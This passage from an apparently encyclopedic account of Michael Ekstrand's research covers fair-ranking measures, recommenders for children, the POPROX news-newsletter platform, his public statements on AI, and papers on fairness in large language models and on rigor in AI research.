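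Shuffling everything can be less fair than keeping a fixed order. For example, a third book might be irrelevant to the request and belong in third place, with a target of 0.25. A complete shuffle would give all three books an average exposure of about 0.58, for a score of 0.167. That is worse than the fixed order, which still scores 0.125. The researchers show this trade-off by splitting the measure into two parts, one for how unevenly the system spreads exposure and one for how much of it goes to relevant items.

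The method needs to know which items are relevant, which raises the problem that motivated the CAREER project. If nobody in the data has read a new author's novel, the test may treat it as irrelevant and give it a low exposure target. A system could then score well while ranking that author at the bottom. The method also measures average exposure, which no single reader sees. Exposure may take many visits to even out, and a rarely requested item may not get that many.

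In *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022), Diaz and a different group of co-authors recorded expected exposure separately for each pair of user and item. This lets researchers examine both sides together, for example by checking whether a site shows well-paid jobs to men more often than to women.

By 2020 researchers had proposed several other measures of fair ranking, with little guidance on which to use. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) rewrote some of them in the same notation so readers could compare their goals and assumptions, then applied them to search and recommendation data.

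The same ranking can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a list of ten books has five by men followed by five by women. The list is perfectly even if we only count authors, but the men get 97 percent of the exposure under the browsing model above. Other measures divide a group's exposure by its relevance, so they can't be calculated if the data contain no relevant items from that group.

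For the TREC fairness track in 2021 and 2022, research teams searched for Wikipedia articles that volunteer editors could improve. An article that editors never see is unlikely to get better, so a search system that rarely shows articles about some regions or groups of people can leave Wikipedia's coverage of them poor. One part of the task asked for a single list per topic, which the organisers scored on relevance and on which groups received attention. The other part asked for many lists on the same topic and scored them using expected exposure, so a team could do well by putting different articles at the top of different lists.

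### Children as users

Recommenders can disadvantage children in ways that the usual tests don't detect. The 2022 survey cites a 2021 paper by Raj, Milton and Ekstrand on gender stereotypes in what children see. For example, a recommender might show science toys to boys but not to girls. If both groups clicked on what they were shown, the accuracy scores would still be good.

Ekstrand's 2018 study with Pera treated MovieLens users under 18 as a separate age group. Pera later studied recommendations for children at TU Delft with Robin Ungruh and others, but without Ekstrand. They compared the genres that children and mainstream users chose, then how recommendation algorithms treated the two groups. They used the same MovieLens data and a larger music dataset, in which about 8 percent of users were under 18. The children's tastes differed from the majority's, and the algorithms served them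 inconsistently.

The data included so few children that the results might have been specific to those two services. In *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (2025), the team repeated the work on more films and music and added books. Some differences between children and other users appeared in all three domains, others only in particular datasets.

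## Work since 2023: changing whole systems, and positions on AI

At Boise State, Ekstrand measured which people recommenders serve badly. After moving to Drexel, he wrote more about how to fix such problems, and about AI in general. He had already set out part of his approach in a short position paper, *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (2022), in which he and Pera argued that engineers should choose a remedy that suits the particular unfairness and service.

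*Not Just Algorithms*, which he wrote with Lex Beattie, Pera and Henriette Cramer, extends this to all the ways search engines and recommenders affect their users. They give the example of a child who searches for "Sven movie", probably wanting *Frozen*, which has a reindeer named Sven. The search engine may treat "sven" as a misspelling of "seven" and return *Se7en*, an R-rated film about gruesome murders.

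### From a harm to a remedy

The paper covers four broad goals. A system should give people useful results, be usable by people other than educated adults, represent users and the wider world accurately, and protect people from abuse and harmful content. A system can meet one goal and fail another. For example, a shop that keeps recommending baby products to someone who has lost a pregnancy may closely follow that person's past behaviour and still cause distress.

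Engineers then have to turn the goal into something they can measure, and a poor measure can lead them to the wrong remedy. Suppose a music service scores 0.8 for usefulness to one group of listeners and 0.4 for another. If engineers measure only the gap, they can close it by making the first group's recommendations worse. Ekstrand and his co-authors describe the alternative of adding up the logarithms of the groups' scores. Raising the lower score from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.22 to the total, while raising the higher one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. This measure gives engineers more credit for helping the badly served group, and making either group's results worse lowers the total.

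They choose what to change only after that. They can collect better data about people the system serves badly, retrain the algorithm or redesign the interface. Managers can order regular audits and give engineers time to work on the problems they find. A company can also launch a separate service for children, or pay local experts to improve the descriptions of films from their region.

Research on fairness has mostly focused on the algorithm. Ekstrand and his co-authors accept that adjusting it sometimes works, but they want engineers to consider other options first. Reordering a list does little for a child who cannot spell the query, or for a region whose films have poor descriptions.

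Pinterest, a site for sharing and searching images, wanted people with different kinds of hair to find pictures that suited them, and this goal led to a different kind of remedy. The company used software to detect hair patterns in more than 500 million images, and added buttons that let someone searching for "summer hairstyles" choose one of six patterns, such as coily or curly. The change combined image recognition, a new interface and editorial judgement. Because people chose for themselves, the site did not have to guess their hair type from their race or gender.

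The paper is a guide to the options and contains no experiment comparing them. According to the paper, researchers still know little about which remedy works best for which problem. To find out, they need a working service with real users, which few universities have.

### POPROX

The Platform for OPen Research and Online eXperimentation (POPROX) has sent subscribers a free daily email newsletter of Associated Press stories since January 2025. The universities of Minnesota, Clemson, Northwestern, Drexel and Colorado Boulder run it together, according to Clemson University's *Is it possible to get your daily news in a smarter way?*. Ekstrand, Konstan and Kluver are three of its six principal investigators. Its standard recommender runs on LensKit.

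New subscribers agree to take part in research and say how much they like each of 14 topics, such as sport. A researcher who wants to test a new recommender gets ethics approval from their own university, runs the software on their own computers and gives POPROX a web address for requesting recommendations. POPROX assigns some subscribers to the new recommender and emails them the stories it picks. The researcher gets anonymised records of what people clicked, along with their survey answers. Email suits this arrangement because a slow recommender doesn't keep readers waiting, as it would on a web page.

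Researchers mainly measure how often people click at least one story in a newsletter and how often they click any given story. Many subscribers only read the headlines, so POPROX also sends a short weekly survey about their experience. Very few people answered it in the first months.

The low number of clicks makes experiments harder too. In *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2026) used past click records to model how subscribers behave. In the model, a subscriber has roughly a 55 percent chance of looking at a newsletter, and those who look click 0.32 stories on average, or about 18 clicks for every 100 newsletters. The clicks are also very uneven, since many subscribers never click. The team simulated experiments with such subscribers and counted how often a standard statistical test detected a difference built into the simulation.

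By the model's estimates, about 8 percent of newsletters get at least one click. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent, a researcher needs 300 to 400 subscribers for each version of the newsletter. Detecting a rise to between 10 and 11 percent takes 750 to 800. The team has not yet checked these predictions against real experiments.

*POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab*, a 2026 overview, gives POPROX's target of about 10,000 subscribers but not its current number of active readers. The subscribers are all adults in the United States who chose to sign up for an experimental newsletter, so they may not behave like people who scroll through news on a phone.

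Li, Konstan and colleagues (2026) ran a five-week study on POPROX with 120 readers, using an algorithm that balanced topics and the mix of domestic and world news. Readers both saw and read a wider range of stories. The researchers also used a large language model to personalise how the newsletter presented stories, with more mixed results.

### What earlier news research left out

News recommendation is more than 30 years old, and the POPROX team expected to find most of what they needed in published research. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how often they did not find it there. Ekstrand is one of the paper's four authors.

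The team needed an algorithm before they had any readers to learn from. Many published models learn about each article from the people who have clicked it, which works on a stored dataset but not for a newspaper, whose articles are new every morning. The team chose a model called NRMS and trained it on MIND, Microsoft's public news dataset. NRMS turns each headline into a list of numbers and combines the headlines a person has clicked into a similar list. It then recommends stories whose numbers match the person's. But the model uses only headlines, so it ignores the topic labels and other information that the Associated Press supplies. It also represents all of a person's interests with one list, which may work poorly for a reader who likes both football and opera.

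Letting readers choose their topics was harder. News sites commonly offer this, but the team found no research paper on news recommendation that used such choices. As a workaround, they gave NRMS a written definition of each topic as though it were a headline. The system scores each story once against the topics a reader likes and once against the topics they dislike, then subtracts the second score from the first. This seems to work acceptably for people with narrow interests. The team had no good test of whether the newsletter respected readers' choices, and relied largely on looking at the recommendations.

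Newspapers divide their pages into sections, but researchers mostly study how to rank a single list. The team found little advice on combining a section of top news with a personalized one. In 2025 they still sent a single list, partly because the usual offline tests are hard to use on anything else. By 2026 the typical newsletter had five sections of three stories each.

There was also almost nothing on how long readers take to respond to a new recommender, or how long the effect lasts after an experiment ends. Researchers need to know this to run one experiment after another on the same subscribers.

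Higley and his co-authors blame these gaps on the field's habit of competing for the best score on a narrow task, and on reviewers who want every result to apply to many datasets, when a working service has to fit its own data and readers. Their evidence comes from building one newsletter, and they may have missed useful papers. Still, four specialists spent two years looking for ways to build features common on commercial news sites, which suggests that the gaps are real.

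Ekstrand also co-wrote *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), which proposes that the people affected by a recommender, including its users and the people who supply its items, should be full co-designers. Researchers usually bring them in only as study participants, when the main decisions may already have been made.

### Public positions on AI

Ekstrand has stated most of his views on AI jointly with others. In June 2023 he signed a public statement as one of the five members of FAccT's Executive Committee. The signatories wrote that their research had long anticipated the harms of AI, such as inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They asked policymakers to base policy on this research and make full use of existing tools for designing, auditing or resisting AI systems.

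Two better-known appeals had come out that spring. In an open letter in March, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a one-sentence statement in May, the Center for AI Safety called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The FAccT signatories named neither document and did not ask for a pause, but they welcomed "the growing calls" to develop AI in the public interest. They also referred to systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", which is compatible with concern about more advanced AI.

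More than 250 other people signed the statement. They included well-known critics of present-day AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, and researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Andrew Critch, David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Zachary Kenton were among the alignment researchers. These groups often disagree about which risks matter most, but they could all sign partly because the statement is short and does not name any particular law or policy.

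The statement is therefore weak evidence of how Ekstrand himself would rank the risks. He does not seem to have written at length about whether AI could threaten human survival. His later public work, such as the 2026 SIGIR workshop on justice, emancipation and democracy, has been about who controls information.

Ekstrand had worked with Hadfield-Menell before the statement. They and 19 others wrote *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the goals recommenders should be designed to serve. A journal version followed in 2024. The authors came from universities, civil society groups, the BBC and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. They knew how large recommenders work, though some were also writing about their employers' products.

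Stray and his co-authors define values as what a person or group considers important in life. They wrote about values because a list of harms to avoid is not enough to design a system. An engineer can program a news recommender not to promote false stories, but must still decide how it will choose among the true ones. Stray's team made their list of values by combining earlier lists and asking roughly 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, which values mattered for different kinds of recommender.

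The values often conflict. For example, a video site might be able to infer that a user has an eating disorder. If that user asks for dieting videos, the site can respect the request or try to protect the user's health. The authors give no general rule for such cases, but they list finding better ways to settle them among the open problems.

### Can a language model be fair?

Ekstrand and four others co-wrote *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The paper examines whether existing definitions of fairness can apply to large language models (LLMs), general-purpose AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and do many other tasks. Researchers already knew that a system usually cannot satisfy several of these definitions at once. The paper makes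 the stronger claim that a general-purpose model cannot reliably satisfy even one.

One definition, fairness through unawareness, requires a system to make decisions without information such as gender. A bank can delete the gender column from its records, but ordinary text contains many clues to such information, and LLMs can often guess people's age, sex and location from what they post online. Removing the clues can also remove meaning from the text. If a story says that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal" removes the reason the trip was easy.

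Provider fairness, which Ekstrand had studied for book authors, raises a different problem with LLMs. If someone asks an LLM for coffee shops in San Francisco, researchers can check whether similar shops get similar exposure. But if the person asks how to roast coffee beans, the LLM may combine information from several websites without sending the reader to any of them, in which case the sites' exposure is equal only because it is zero for all of them.

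Group fairness compares results between groups, so it depends on who is using the system. Suppose a program shortlists every job applicant with a degree. In a city where 40 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women applying have degrees, it selects both at the same rate. In another city, where 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women have degrees, it selects men at a higher rate. Engineers can adjust a hiring program for one city, but people use a general-purpose LLM everywhere and for many tasks.

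The paper finds similar problems with definitions of fairness based on individuals. One requires similar people to get similar results, but no single measure of similarity works for medical advice, job applications and poetry. Another requires that a person would have got the same answer if, say, their gender had been different. To check this, researchers have to know what else in the person's life would have changed, which is difficult even for one task.

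Some researchers have tried to remove gender from a model's internal representation of people and words. Doing so may help with loan decisions, but the same model may need information about gender or pregnancy to give medical advice. Two systems that each pass a fairness test can fail it when combined, for example when one writes instructions for a picture and the other generates it.

The paper still recommends that developers share information about how people use their models and what answers they get. Researchers could then test a model for a particular use, such as screening CVs, with help from the people it affects. Because there are too many uses to test by hand, the paper also suggests using AI to write test questions and judge the answers. It warns that an AI judge may have the same blind spots as the model it is testing.

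"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument. The authors acknowledge that they have no mathematical proof and that someone may invent a definition of fairness that suits general-purpose models. They also did not measure how close a model can come to satisfying existing definitions. Some of the obstacles they describe could shrink, since developers could publish their training data, and engineers may learn to hide gender from a model for one task and restore it for the next. The argument is most convincing against a company that calls its model fair in general, and it gives no reason to doubt a careful test of one model in one job.

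### Six kinds of rigor

*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers have too narrow an idea of good work. Its ten authors include Ekstrand and Fernando Diaz, with whom he had developed the expected exposure measure. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

According to Olteanu and her co-authors, AI researchers usually judge rigor by methods, such as whether the mathematics is correct and whether a new system has beaten enough others on large tests. They keep this as methodological rigor, but add that a test must measure what it is supposed to measure. They then describe five other kinds:

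- Epistemic rigor concerns the knowledge that a project takes for granted. Some researchers have tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Good statistics cannot rescue such work, because it assumes that a person's looks reveal their character.
- Normative rigor means being open about the values behind the work. Researchers who replace human volunteers with simulated ones save time and money, but people who study human experience may think that taking part matters in itself.
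- Conceptual rigor means defining terms clearly. AI researchers use "hallucination" for false statements, for nonsense and for anything missing from the training data, so two studies of it may be measuring different things.
- Reporting rigor concerns which results researchers publish and how they present them.
- Interpretative rigor concerns what they conclude from the results. A system with a high score on a mathematics test might be good at textbook algebra, or it might reason like a human expert. The second claim may be true, but it needs more evidence than the score.

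The paper's example of reporting comes from recommender systems. One user has 90 ratings in a test and another has 10. Algorithm A predicts 80 percent of the first user's ratings correctly and 20 percent of the second's, while algorithm B predicts 60 percent correctly for each. Averaged over all ratings, A scores 74 percent and B scores 60, but averaged over users, A scores 50 percent and B still scores 60. Both calculations are correct, but A comes out ahead in the first only because it counts the heavy user nine times as much. Ekstrand had met the same problem in his research on which users benefit when a system performs well on average.

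Olteanu and her co-authors expect some researchers to reply that values and background assumptions are somebody else's job. They answer that everyone who chooses a problem has already judged what matters and should be able to defend that judgement. Others may think that the six kinds only rename what scientists call validity, meaning whether a study supports its conclusions. The authors accept that the two overlap. But a study can measure a concept exactly as its authors defined it and still mislead if the definition was poor.

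They offer these categories as a way to discuss research, without fixed rules for passing or failing it. This makes the categories easy to apply to many kinds of work, but two reviewers could use them and still disagree about the same paper. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead uses three categories (conceptual, epistemic and operational rigor) and treats the six as an alternative aimed at responsible research practice. Its main concern is that engineers can build very capable AI systems with little understanding of how or why they work.
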